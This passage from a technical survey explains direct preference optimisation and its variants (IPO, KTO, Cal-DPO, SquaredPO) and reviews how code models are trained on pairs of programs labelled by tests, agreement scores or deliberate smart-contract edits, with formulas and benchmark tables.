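A pair of programs that differ in one line seems risky. Suppose the working program contains `<=` where the broken one contains `<`, and the rest is identical. The programs are the same up to that token, so their contributions to the margin cancel and DPO doesn't train on that text. At the token itself, the pair resembles the single-token experiments. DPO favours `<=` over `<`, but a third option such as `==` may gain probability from both.

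After that token, the programs continue with the same text in slightly different contexts. DPO raises the probability of these lines in the working program and lowers it in the broken one. Because the contexts are similar, the two updates largely cancel, and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is close to $\|g_w\|^2$. A small difference between these two quantities can then determine whether the working program becomes more or less probable.

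There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Razin and colleagues tested no code, and their result on edit distance suggests that nearly identical text alone doesn't cause displacement. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) states that the fall in probability harms coding and maths, but it cites other papers for this. Its own benchmarks include maths but no coding.

A fall in the chosen program's probability isn't necessarily a problem. Most programming problems have many correct solutions, and even renaming a variable gives a different text with the same behaviour. If the lost probability goes to other working programs, the model is as likely to write a working program as before. Developers can check this by measuring pass@1 after training.

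### Labels that never disagree

Unit tests create another difficulty for DPO. Because a passing program always beats a failing one, the loss keeps improving as the margin grows.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty loses its effect when one answer always wins, because the best policy then gives the other answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. The problem also affects human preferences when there are few labels. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three judges will all prefer it about half the time, and a dataset with one label per pair makes every preference look unanimous. According to the paper, a separate reward model offers some protection, because in practice it underfits such labels and its scores stay finite.

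Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO in effect maximises $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability that an answer wins a comparison, and this grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. IPO maximises $p$ itself, which cannot exceed 1. With $a = \log \rho_\theta(y_w)$ for the chosen answer's log-ratio and $b = \log \rho_\theta(y_l)$ for the rejected answer's, its loss is

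$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(a - b - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO therefore has a target for the gap, and overshooting it increases the loss. The table shows the gap that minimises each loss when beta is 0.1 and many judges compare the same two answers.

| Judges who prefer the first answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
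| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

But IPO doesn't prevent displacement. Log-ratios of −2 for the preferred answer and −7 for the rejected one meet the target difference of 5 exactly, as do +3 and −2. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not either probability itself. Razin and colleagues repeated their single-prompt experiments with IPO and again saw displacement.

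As with DPO, a low IPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model favours the chosen answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model with a low IPO loss still favours the rejected answer when the reference model favoured it by more than the target margin. The original evidence for IPO was also limited, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared it with DPO on small artificial choice problems, not on language models.

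### Changing the loss

Several variants of DPO aim to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. The table gives each variant's loss for one pair, with its value when both answers have become less probable (log-ratios of −2 and −7) and when the chosen one has become more probable (+3 and −2). The losses have different scales, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Loss for one pair | −2 and −7 | +3 and −2 |
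|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(a-b))$ | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | $-\log\sigma(\beta(a-b-\lambda\max(0,-a)))$ | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | $-\log\sigma(\beta(a-\log(\lambda e^{b}+1-\lambda)))$ | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Added likelihood term, $\alpha=1$ | $-\log\sigma(\beta(a-b))-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ | 5.69 | 0.69 |
| KTO, $z_0=0$ | $2-\sigma(\beta(a-z_0))-\sigma(\beta(z_0-b))$ | 0.88 | 0.88 |
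| DPO-Shift, $f=0.8$ | $-\log\sigma(\beta(a-fb))$ | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SquaredPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(ae^{-a}-be^{-b}))$ | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(a-b)+(a-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2+(b+\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | 53.0 | 13.0 |

All values assume a beta of 0.1 and, for the likelihood term, a reference probability of 4%.

DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024) reduces the margin whenever the chosen answer is less probable than it was under the reference model. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that training can compensate by pushing the rejected answer down further. In the example, a rejected log-ratio of −17 brings the loss back to 0.47. The paper's method, Bounded-DPO, limits the rejected answer's contribution by replacing the policy's probability for that answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. With an equal mixture, the rejected answer can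 add at most 0.69 to the gap, however improbable it becomes. Cho and colleagues prove that, with this mixture, the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability if the model trains on a single pair and the loss falls at every step.

Results for DPO-Positive are mixed. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that, with about 100,000 training examples and up to five passes over them, DPO-Positive widened the log-probability gap less effectively than DPO. In a comparison by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred DPO-Positive's summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 73.0% of the time, against 71.2% for DPO. For dialogue, the figures were 68.8% for DPO-Positive and 69.3% for DPO.

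The added likelihood term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, done alongside DPO. Its weight $\alpha$ is hard to set. Cho and colleagues note that DPO pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with a strength that is at most beta and falls as the model separates the pair, while the added term keeps pushing with strength $\alpha$. With a beta of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 1, the added term is at least ten times as strong. When they mapped the loss for a simple example, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less left DPO's problem in place, and an $\alpha$ of 10 favoured moving far from the reference model.

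In the refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, adding the term gave worse results than plain DPO on both summaries and dialogue.

### KTO: learning from single answers

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers that carry only a label of desirable or undesirable. The name comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are more sensitive to losses. For an answer with log-ratio $r$, the KTO loss is

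$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Computing it exactly would require new samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. When there are ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, they recommend setting $\lambda_D$ to between 10 and 15 times $\lambda_U$.

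KTO's data format suits unit tests, which label each program separately. If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, they give no preference pair, but KTO can still use every attempt. Researchers have also applied KTO to individual functions within a program.

KTO gives little weight to answers that are very far on the wrong side of the reference point, whereas DPO gives badly ordered pairs the most weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps when such answers are mislabelled, but it may also make the model ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

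The table shows almost no difference between the two cases, so KTO's separate treatment of each answer does not appear to rule out displacement. When beta times the log-ratios is small, the sigmoid is close to a straight line, so the combined loss for a good and a bad answer again depends mostly on the gap between them. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that with too high a learning rate, the implicit rewards of both desirable and undesirable answers fall. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO is susceptible to displacement.

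In their main benchmark comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferences between chat answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, KTO scored 53.5%, against 40.0% for DPO and 39.0% for the starting model. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, pass@1 was 30.9% for KTO and 30.1% for both DPO and the starting model, a difference of about one of the 164 problems. The training data weren't pairs of working and broken programs, so this result is weak evidence of KTO's value for code.

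### DPO-Shift and other divergences

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. Training then lowers the rejected answer's probability less strongly, which also reduces the side effect of lowering the probability of a similar chosen answer. In a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, the gradients of the two answers had a positive inner product for 71.4% of test pairs, so making the rejected answer less likely usually makes the chosen one less likely too. The drawback is a smaller margin between the two answers, and with a low $f$ the implicit reward ranks fewer pairs correctly.

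With $f$ at 0.95, the trained model's perplexity on held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so the typical probabilities were about 22% and 5% per token. But making the chosen answers more probable didn't reliably improve the output. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores chat answers out of 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 with this setting and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with both. Other settings did somewhat better than DPO, up to 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen, but the best setting differed between the models.

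Another approach is to change the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which have the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. KL uses $f(t) = t \log t$, and other functions lead to the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho_\theta(y_w)) - \beta f'(\rho_\theta(y_l))\big)$$

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that $f$ need not be convex, although earlier work had assumed it must be. For the functions in the paper, the derivation works if the slope $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero.

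They also prove that resisting displacement requires $f$ to have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above. DPO's loss involves only the answers in the dataset, so it also corresponds to an objective that penalises changes to the probabilities of those answers alone. The KL function has its minimum at $t = 1/e$, or 37% of the reference probability. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that objective reduces every answer in the dataset to 37% of its reference probability or less.

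Pipano and colleagues choose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1, and call the result SquaredPO. They describe it as DPO with a beta that rises as an answer becomes less probable. But its loss is nearly zero when the chosen answer's log-ratio is −2 and the rejected answer's is −7, so it doesn't directly penalise a fall in the chosen answer's probability. It seems to work mainly by ending the training on a pair early. Suppose beta is 0.01, as in their experiments, and the chosen answer's probability hasn't changed. When the rejected answer's log-ratio reaches −6, SquaredPO's margin is 24 and its gradient is almost zero, while DPO's margin is only 0.06.

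Their experiments are consistent with this. They used DPO and SquaredPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise forum posts, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with the original model's. After one pass over the data, DPO won 51.8% of comparisons and SquaredPO 50.8%. After four passes, DPO won 34.7% and SquaredPO 51.0%. SquaredPO prevented the damage from overtraining but barely improved on the original model. It still made the chosen answers less probable, but by less than DPO did. With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% for SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues didn't tune the settings for SquaredPO, and they prove that their condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient.

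### What Cal-DPO calibrates

Cal-DPO (calibrated direct preference optimisation) calibrates the scale of the implicit reward, not the agreement between the model's confidence and its correctness, a distinction Xiao and colleagues make explicitly. Their loss adds two squared terms that give each answer its own target. When numerical rewards are unavailable, they assign ½ to every chosen answer and −½ to every rejected one, so at a beta of 0.1 the targets for the log-ratios are +5 and −5. The loss therefore heavily penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability, as the table shows.

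Xiao and colleagues also trained a Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. The chosen answers' implicit reward fell below zero under DPO, but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO. The GSM8K score fell from 28.1% to 21.8% with DPO and rose to 34.9% with Cal-DPO. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a slight improvement from DPO with a similar model and the same dataset. In the larger runs of *Differential Information Distribution*, Cal-DPO did not consistently prevent displacement.

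A target of +5 requires the chosen answer to become about 148 times as probable as before, regardless of how often the model already solves the problem. A model could meet all of Cal-DPO's targets and still output 95% confidence for programs that fail half the time.

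## Building pairs from correct and incorrect programs

The basic method for building preference pairs from code is to sample several programs per problem, run the tests on each, and pair a program that passes with one that fails. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, used a simple version of this method with problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. They sampled eight programs per problem and counted a program as correct only if it gave the expected output on every test. They then drew one passing and one failing program per problem at random, which gave about 3,000 pairs. DPO on these pairs raised CodeQwen1.5-7B's pass@1 on HumanEval from 82.9% to 87.8%, or about eight more of the 164 problems. Its score on MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, rose from 78.3% to 80.4%.

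### Which problems yield a pair

A problem yields a pair only if the attempts include at least one pass and one failure. If each of $n$ independent attempts passes with probability $p$, the chance of such a mixed result is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

where the two subtracted terms are the chances that every attempt passes and that every attempt fails.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
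|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 15% | 33% | 87% |

Very hard and very easy problems mostly drop out, because their samples rarely include both a correct and an incorrect program. Losing the hard problems matters more, since the model can't yet solve them, while it has almost nothing left to learn from the easy ones. Extra sampling recovers the hard problems slowly. At a pass rate of 2%, it takes 114 attempts to have a 90% chance of a pair.

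In *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 programs for each of 384 MBPP training problems and kept a problem if at least two programs passed and one failed. This filter kept 48% of the problems for StarCoder-1B, 55% for StarCoder-3B, 65% for CodeLlama-7B and 68% for CodeLlama-13B. The share rose with model size, so most of the discarded problems were probably too hard rather than too easy. With a much stronger model, the filter would start to discard problems because every program passed.

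### Choosing the two programs

The programs can come from the model being trained or from another model. To compare these sources, Miao and colleagues built one set of pairs with CodeQwen1.5-7B and another with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, then trained each model on its own pairs and on the other's.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | Own pairs | Borrowed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | HumanEval | 82.9% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
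| CodeQwen1.5-7B | MBPP | 78.3% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | HumanEval | 76.8% | 78.7% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MBPP | 74.3% | 76.5% | 73.5% |

On-policy pairs did better each time, though sometimes by only a problem or two, and training on borrowed pairs lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score on MBPP. One likely reason is that a borrowed program can contain mistakes the model in training would rarely make, so making those mistakes less probable changes little.

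The choice of failing program also matters. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) discards programs that don't run, so that the pairs teach the model about logic and not syntax. Adding these programs back as rejected answers didn't consistently improve results. Gee and colleagues trained for 30 passes over the data and drew a new pair for every problem at the start of each pass. A problem with 40 passing and 60 failing programs has 2,400 possible pairs. StarCoder-1B reached a higher pass@1 with changing pairs than with fixed ones.

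These methods all use all-or-nothing labels, but developers could instead compare the share of tests that each program passes. A program that passes nine tests out of ten could then be preferred to one that passes two, which would bring back some of the hard problems where no program passes all ten. However, this share can be a poor measure of how close a program is to working. For example, a function that should recognise prime numbers but always returns False passes every test on a non-prime number, while one with the right logic fails every test if it prints its answer instead of returning it.

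Miao and colleagues argue that coarse labels are enough because DPO learns finer distinctions by itself. They give two examples in which the implicit reward separates a pair of wrong programs that a rule based on test results would score equally. One example counts against their argument because its two programs behave identically. The task is to check whether a number stays the same when its digits are reversed twice, and both programs return True for zero and the last digit for any other number. The implicit rewards still differ by 0.74, which can only reflect how the programs are written.

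### Pairs for speed

Running a program also shows how fast it is. Gee and colleagues ran each program 50 times and accepted the timing if the standard deviation was at most 10% of the mean. They repeated the whole procedure five times and averaged the results. They compared three datasets: pairs with one passing and one failing program, pairs with a fast and a slow program that both work, and both kinds of pairs together.

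The speed pairs reduced the median running time by at most 6% on MBPP and 3% on HumanEval. Models trained with DPO also wrote shorter programs, by up to 48% on MBPP and 23% on HumanEval, partly because they stopped adding comments, tests and example calls. On MBPP, the speed pairs improved correctness about as much as the pass/fail pairs did, even though both programs in a speed pair work. Pass/fail pairs gave the best correctness on HumanEval but somewhat slower programs. Using both kinds of pairs improved both correctness and speed, but was not the best choice for either.

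The correctness gains may not extend far beyond the training problems. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a reproduction of the method on eight other models. MBPP scores rose for seven of them, but HumanEval scores fell clearly for four and rose for only two. Zhang, Li and colleagues had little reason to tune the reproduction, since CodeDPO is a competing method, but the pattern is what one would expect from training on a few hundred MBPP problems.

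CodeDPO includes 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed. On problems that a model solved both before and after training, its later programs ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast on average as its earlier ones, and 20% to 45% of them were at least 10% faster.

### Tests written by a stronger model

Most programming tasks come without tests. PLUM has GPT-4 write a reference solution and a set of tests for each task, and keeps the tests only if the solution passes them. For tasks from OSS-Instruct, a public collection of coding instructions, 64% of GPT-4's attempts passed this check, compared with 42% and 46% for two other collections. The check removes tests that contradict GPT-4's solution, but if GPT-4 misreads the task, the solution and the tests can agree and both be wrong. Each task also has only three to five tests, so some broken programs will pass.

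The model being trained then writes 20 programs per task, or 50 for the collection with the least clear instructions. PLUM drops any task with no passing program. For DPO, it pairs passing and failing programs at random; for KTO, it uses all of them. In the OSS-Instruct experiments, KTO beat DPO on HumanEval for four of six models and tied for the other two. With DPO, one of the six, a version of CodeLlama, fell from 72.6% to 71.3%. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark of programming-contest problems, the largest improvement was 11.8%.

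### Programs and tests that score each other

CodeDPO drops the assumption that the tests are right. A model writes 15 programs and 15 tests for each problem, and a computer runs every program on every test. The method then assumes that a program is more likely to be correct if it passes reliable tests, and that a test is more likely to be reliable if good programs pass it. This is circular in the same way as PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a page is important if important pages link to it. The solution is also similar. Every program $c$ and test $t$ starts with a score of 1, and each round updates all the scores from the previous ones:

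$$S_{\text{new}}(c) = (1-d)\,S(c) + d \sum_{t\,:\,c \text{ passes } t} S(t), \qquad S_{\text{new}}(t) = (1-d)\,S(t) + d \sum_{c\,:\,c \text{ passes } t} S(c)$$

The setting $d$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of each new score comes from the other side.

Suppose programs A and B both pass tests 1 and 2, program C passes only test 3, and $d$ is 0.5. In the first round, A's score becomes $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1+1) = 1.5$, while C's stays at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. In the second round, tests 1 and 2 each have a score of 1.5, so A's score rises to $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times (1.5+1.5) = 2.25$.

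| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs A and B | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Program C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Test 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A or B becomes the chosen program and C the rejected one. With the paper's settings of ten rounds and $d = 0.85$, A's score would reach about 470 while C's stayed at 1. The paper's example code updates the tests before the programs, which makes the scores grow faster but doesn't change the ranking here. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

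The same numbers can come from a case in which C is the only correct program. Take the earlier task of adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and suppose that A and B both forget the word "odd". The model made the same mistake when it wrote two of the three tests:

| Test | List | Expected by the test | Correct answer | A and B return | C returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 13, 24, 321 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
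| 2 | 2, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The scores are the same as before, so CodeDPO chooses a broken program over the working one. It discards pairs with nearly equal scores, but that doesn't help because the gap is wide and grows with every round. The method measures agreement, which is evidence of correctness only if mistakes tend to differ. When one model writes both the programs and the tests, a confusing problem statement can produce the same mistake in many of them.

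On average, though, the scores seem to work well. CodeDPO ranked model-written programs for the HumanEval problems and compared the rankings with the results of the benchmark's own tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.86 with the mutual scores, 0.77 with a simple count of passed tests and 0.61 with a rule that a program must pass every generated test. The methods came out in the same order after training. DeepSeekCoder-1.3B improved from 31.5% on HumanEval to 42.1% with the mutual scores, 37.2% with counting and 34.8% with the all-or-nothing rule. Pairs of randomly selected programs reduced its score to 21.3%. On MBPP, however, another small model, Phi-2, did as well with the all-or-nothing rule as with the mutual scores.

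CodeDPO uses off-policy data. DeepSeekCoder-v2, which is newer than any of the models being trained, wrote all the programs. Much of the improvement probably comes from imitating this newer model, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Miao and colleagues' finding about borrowed pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the best programs raised DeepSeekCoder-1.3B to 39.0%, and the CodeDPO loss includes the added likelihood term, which rewards imitating the chosen program.

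### Joining each program to a test

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, also rely on programs and tests that a model writes for itself, but put a test into each answer. Their method first selects two programs and two tests:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the hardest that this program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
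3. The rejected test is the easiest that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests, among those that fail the rejected test.

The chosen answer then consists of the chosen program, a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the following assertions, and the chosen test. The rejected answer has the same form. Even if both tests are wrong, the chosen program still passes the test attached to it and the rejected program still fails its own. The label therefore guarantees that the chosen program matches its test, but not that the program is correct.

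To check the pairs, the DSTC team evaluated the programs with tests from a much larger model. The selection raised the share of correct programs among the chosen answers from 45.1% to 51.9% and lowered it among the rejected answers from 23.1% to 16.7%. Pairs with a correct chosen program and an incorrect rejected one rose from 26.2% to 36.9% of the total. The remaining shares follow from these figures:

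| Chosen program | Rejected program | Ordinary selection | DSTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| Correct | Correct | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Few pairs have the worse program labeled as better. The main weakness is that both programs are broken in nearly half of all pairs, so the "better" one is at best less broken.

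StarCoder2-15B-Instruct scored 72.0% on HumanEval before training, 70.1% after ordinary DPO on self-generated pairs, and 74.4% with DSTC. DSTC made a larger difference with KTO, where the score was 62.8% without it and 73.8% with it. Joining the tests to the programs may not be essential. Omitting that step lowered the HumanEval score to 72.0% but slightly raised the MBPP score, from 76.4% to 76.7%.

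### Agreement without expected outputs

It is easier to invent an input for a program than to know the correct output. Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, therefore use only problem descriptions and test inputs. Their method, ConSelf, samples 15 programs per problem, runs them on the inputs, and groups the programs whose outputs are all identical. It then measures how scattered the behaviour is, using what they call code semantic entropy:

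$$H = -\sum_{j} q_j \log q_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of programs in group $j$, leaving out programs that crash on every input. If all 15 programs behave alike, $H$ is 0. If they split into groups of 12, 2 and 1, it is 0.63, and if all 15 differ, it is 2.71. ConSelf rescales these values to between 0 and 1 across the dataset and drops problems above a threshold, which is 0.3 for two of the three models and 0.55 for the third. If 2.71 is the highest value in the dataset, a problem with the 12–2–1 split scores 0.23 and is kept, while one with five groups of three scores 0.59 and is dropped. ConSelf also drops problems where $H$ is 0, since their programs show no difference in behaviour to learn from.

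For each remaining problem, ConSelf gives every program a consensus score, which is the share of programs that produce the same output as it does, averaged over the inputs. The highest-scoring program is the chosen answer, and up to three lower-scoring programs, preferably ones that run, are the rejected answers. ConSelf multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the chosen program's consensus score, so a pair with a score of 0.4 counts half as much as one with 0.8.

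Code semantic entropy was a fairly good guide to difficulty. Its correlation with the pass rate on real tests was −0.72 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and −0.71 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, but only −0.33 for the weaker CodeLlama-7B. Entropy computed from token probabilities was a worse guide, with correlations of −0.36, −0.03 and +0.08 for the three models in the same order. For DeepSeek-Coder, pairs with a correct chosen program and an incorrect rejected one made up about 15% of the data under the loosest filter and more than 60% under the strictest. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate filter because the strictest one left too few problems.

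Filtering mattered more than weighting. DeepSeek-Coder averaged 61.6% across the benchmarks before training and 63.3% after training with the full method. It averaged 62.2% without the weighting and 61.0% without the filter, which is lower than before training.

This method also fails when most of the programs share a mistake. If 13 programs make the same error and 2 are correct, the rescaled entropy is only about 0.15, so the problem passes the filter. An incorrect program becomes the chosen answer with a consensus score of at least 0.87, so the weighting makes this wrongly ordered pair count more than most correctly ordered ones. The zero-entropy rule removes the problem only when all the programs fail in the same way.

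### How large the gains are

The table gives HumanEval pass@1 before and after DPO for the methods that label programs by running them.

| Method | Source of labels | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, 2024 | Existing tests | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| Miao and colleagues, 2024 | Existing tests | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 82.9% | 87.8% |
| PLUM, 2024 | Tests by GPT-4 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.4% | 80.5% |
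| PLUM, 2024 | Tests by GPT-4 | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| PLUM, 2024 | Tests by GPT-4 | Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| CodeDPO, 2024 | Mutual scores | Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 73.2% | 83.5% |
| DSTC, 2024 | Self-written tests | StarCoder2-15B | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| ConSelf, 2026 | Agreement of outputs | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 77.2% | 78.5% |
| ConSelf, 2026 | Agreement of outputs | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 88.2% | 91.5% |

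Most of the gains are between one and five percentage points, or two to eight problems. They are hard to compare across papers. PLUM and CodeDPO report starting scores for Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B that differ by 3.6 points, more than several of the gains. CodeDPO's larger improvement also includes what the model learned from a newer model. These models are all small and far behind current ones, so the results are better evidence of which pairs work better than of how much preference training would help a leading model today.

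### Ratings from an AI judge

Some qualities of code, such as readability, have no test. For each of 10,000 programming instructions, *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and Sahraoui, 2024) collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 14. GPT-3.5-Turbo read the answers, without running the programs, and rated them from 1 to 5 on one of five criteria: instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability or style. The highest-rated answer became the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one.

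Weyssow and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on 9,500 of these pairs and had AI judges give its answers to the other 500 instructions a score out of 10. They also tested the model on HumanEval.

| Training | GPT-3.5-Turbo's score | GPT-4-Turbo's score | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
| SFT | 6.51 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
| DPO | 7.15 | 5.08 | 42.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.36 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

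GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had also labelled the training pairs, rated the model's outputs clearly higher when DPO was added after SFT, while GPT-4-Turbo rated them almost the same. Adding DPO lowered pass@1 by eight points. The final model still writes more correct programs than the original, as Weyssow and colleagues emphasise, but the gain came from SFT, and DPO reversed more than half of it. They attribute the smaller gains with DPO to the labels, which reflect the five criteria rather than correctness.

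### Code that is hard to run

Some programs can't easily be tested in isolation. Smart contracts, which hold and transfer assets on a blockchain, often depend on other contracts and on particular compiler versions. *RAPO-Sol* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs of Solidity contracts without running any code. The chosen answer is an existing contract, and the rejected answer is a copy with a few deliberate errors. In one example, the original lets only the owner withdraw the contract's balance. The rejected copy lacks the line that checks for the owner, so anyone could withdraw the balance.

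The edits target safety checks, the settings that control who can call a function, the handling of data and caller identity, and payments. A simple filter removes copies that are unchanged or structurally damaged, but nothing checks that a copy compiles or behaves differently from the original. Some edits, such as changing where a function's input is stored, may affect only what the program costs to run.

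Wang and colleagues compared these edits with two simpler kinds, using models they had already fine-tuned on contracts. They measured the results with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference contract, and SolidityScore, which compares the texts' internal representations in a language model and gives more weight to Solidity-specific terms. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

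| Rejected contract | BLEU | SolidityScore |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 38.7 | 0.672 |
| Renamed variables, added comments and similar edits | 37.7 | 0.668 |
| General logic errors, such as flipped comparisons | 39.0 | 0.663 |
| Solidity-specific errors | 41.3 | 0.707 |

Only the Solidity-specific errors improved both measures for all three models in the comparison, which also included CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For DeepSeek-Coder, renamed variables and similar edits also raised both measures, but by much less. Small edits worked best, with a BLEU score of 41.3 when about 10% of the eligible places were changed. Changing 70% gave 37.6, which was worse than no DPO. A heavily damaged contract is easy to tell from the original, so the model learns little from the pair about the subtle errors it might make. A lightly edited contract shares almost all its text with the chosen one, and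 other methods take this further by training only on the part that differs.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure shows whether a contract works. A generated contract that matched the reference except for a missing owner check would score almost perfectly on BLEU, even though anyone could withdraw its balance.

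## Training on the part of the program that is wrong

Often only a small part of a broken program is wrong. In *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) show a 17-line program that should compute x² − y² and check whether the result is prime. The working and broken versions differ only in line 16, where the broken one computes xy − (x − y)². For x = 5 and y = 4, the broken version gets 19, which is prime, instead of 9, which is not. If the two versions form a preference pair, the labels "chosen" and "rejected" apply to all 17 lines, including the 16 that are identical.

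A program's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its parts. Write $p$ for the shared beginning, $m_w$ and $m_l$ for the part that differs, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the shared ending after the right and the wrong line. The DPO margin is then

$$\beta\big((p + m_w + s_w) - (p + m_l + s_l)\big) = \beta(m_w - m_l) + \beta(s_w - s_l)$$

As in the earlier case of `<=` and `<`, the shared beginning cancels in DPO's loss but the ending doesn't, so DPO makes line 17 less probable after the wrong line 16, even though line 17 is correct. This can reduce the loss without making the model less likely to write the wrong line. Nothing cancels in KTO, so it lowers the probability of every token in a failing program, including the beginning.

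### Finding the part that differs

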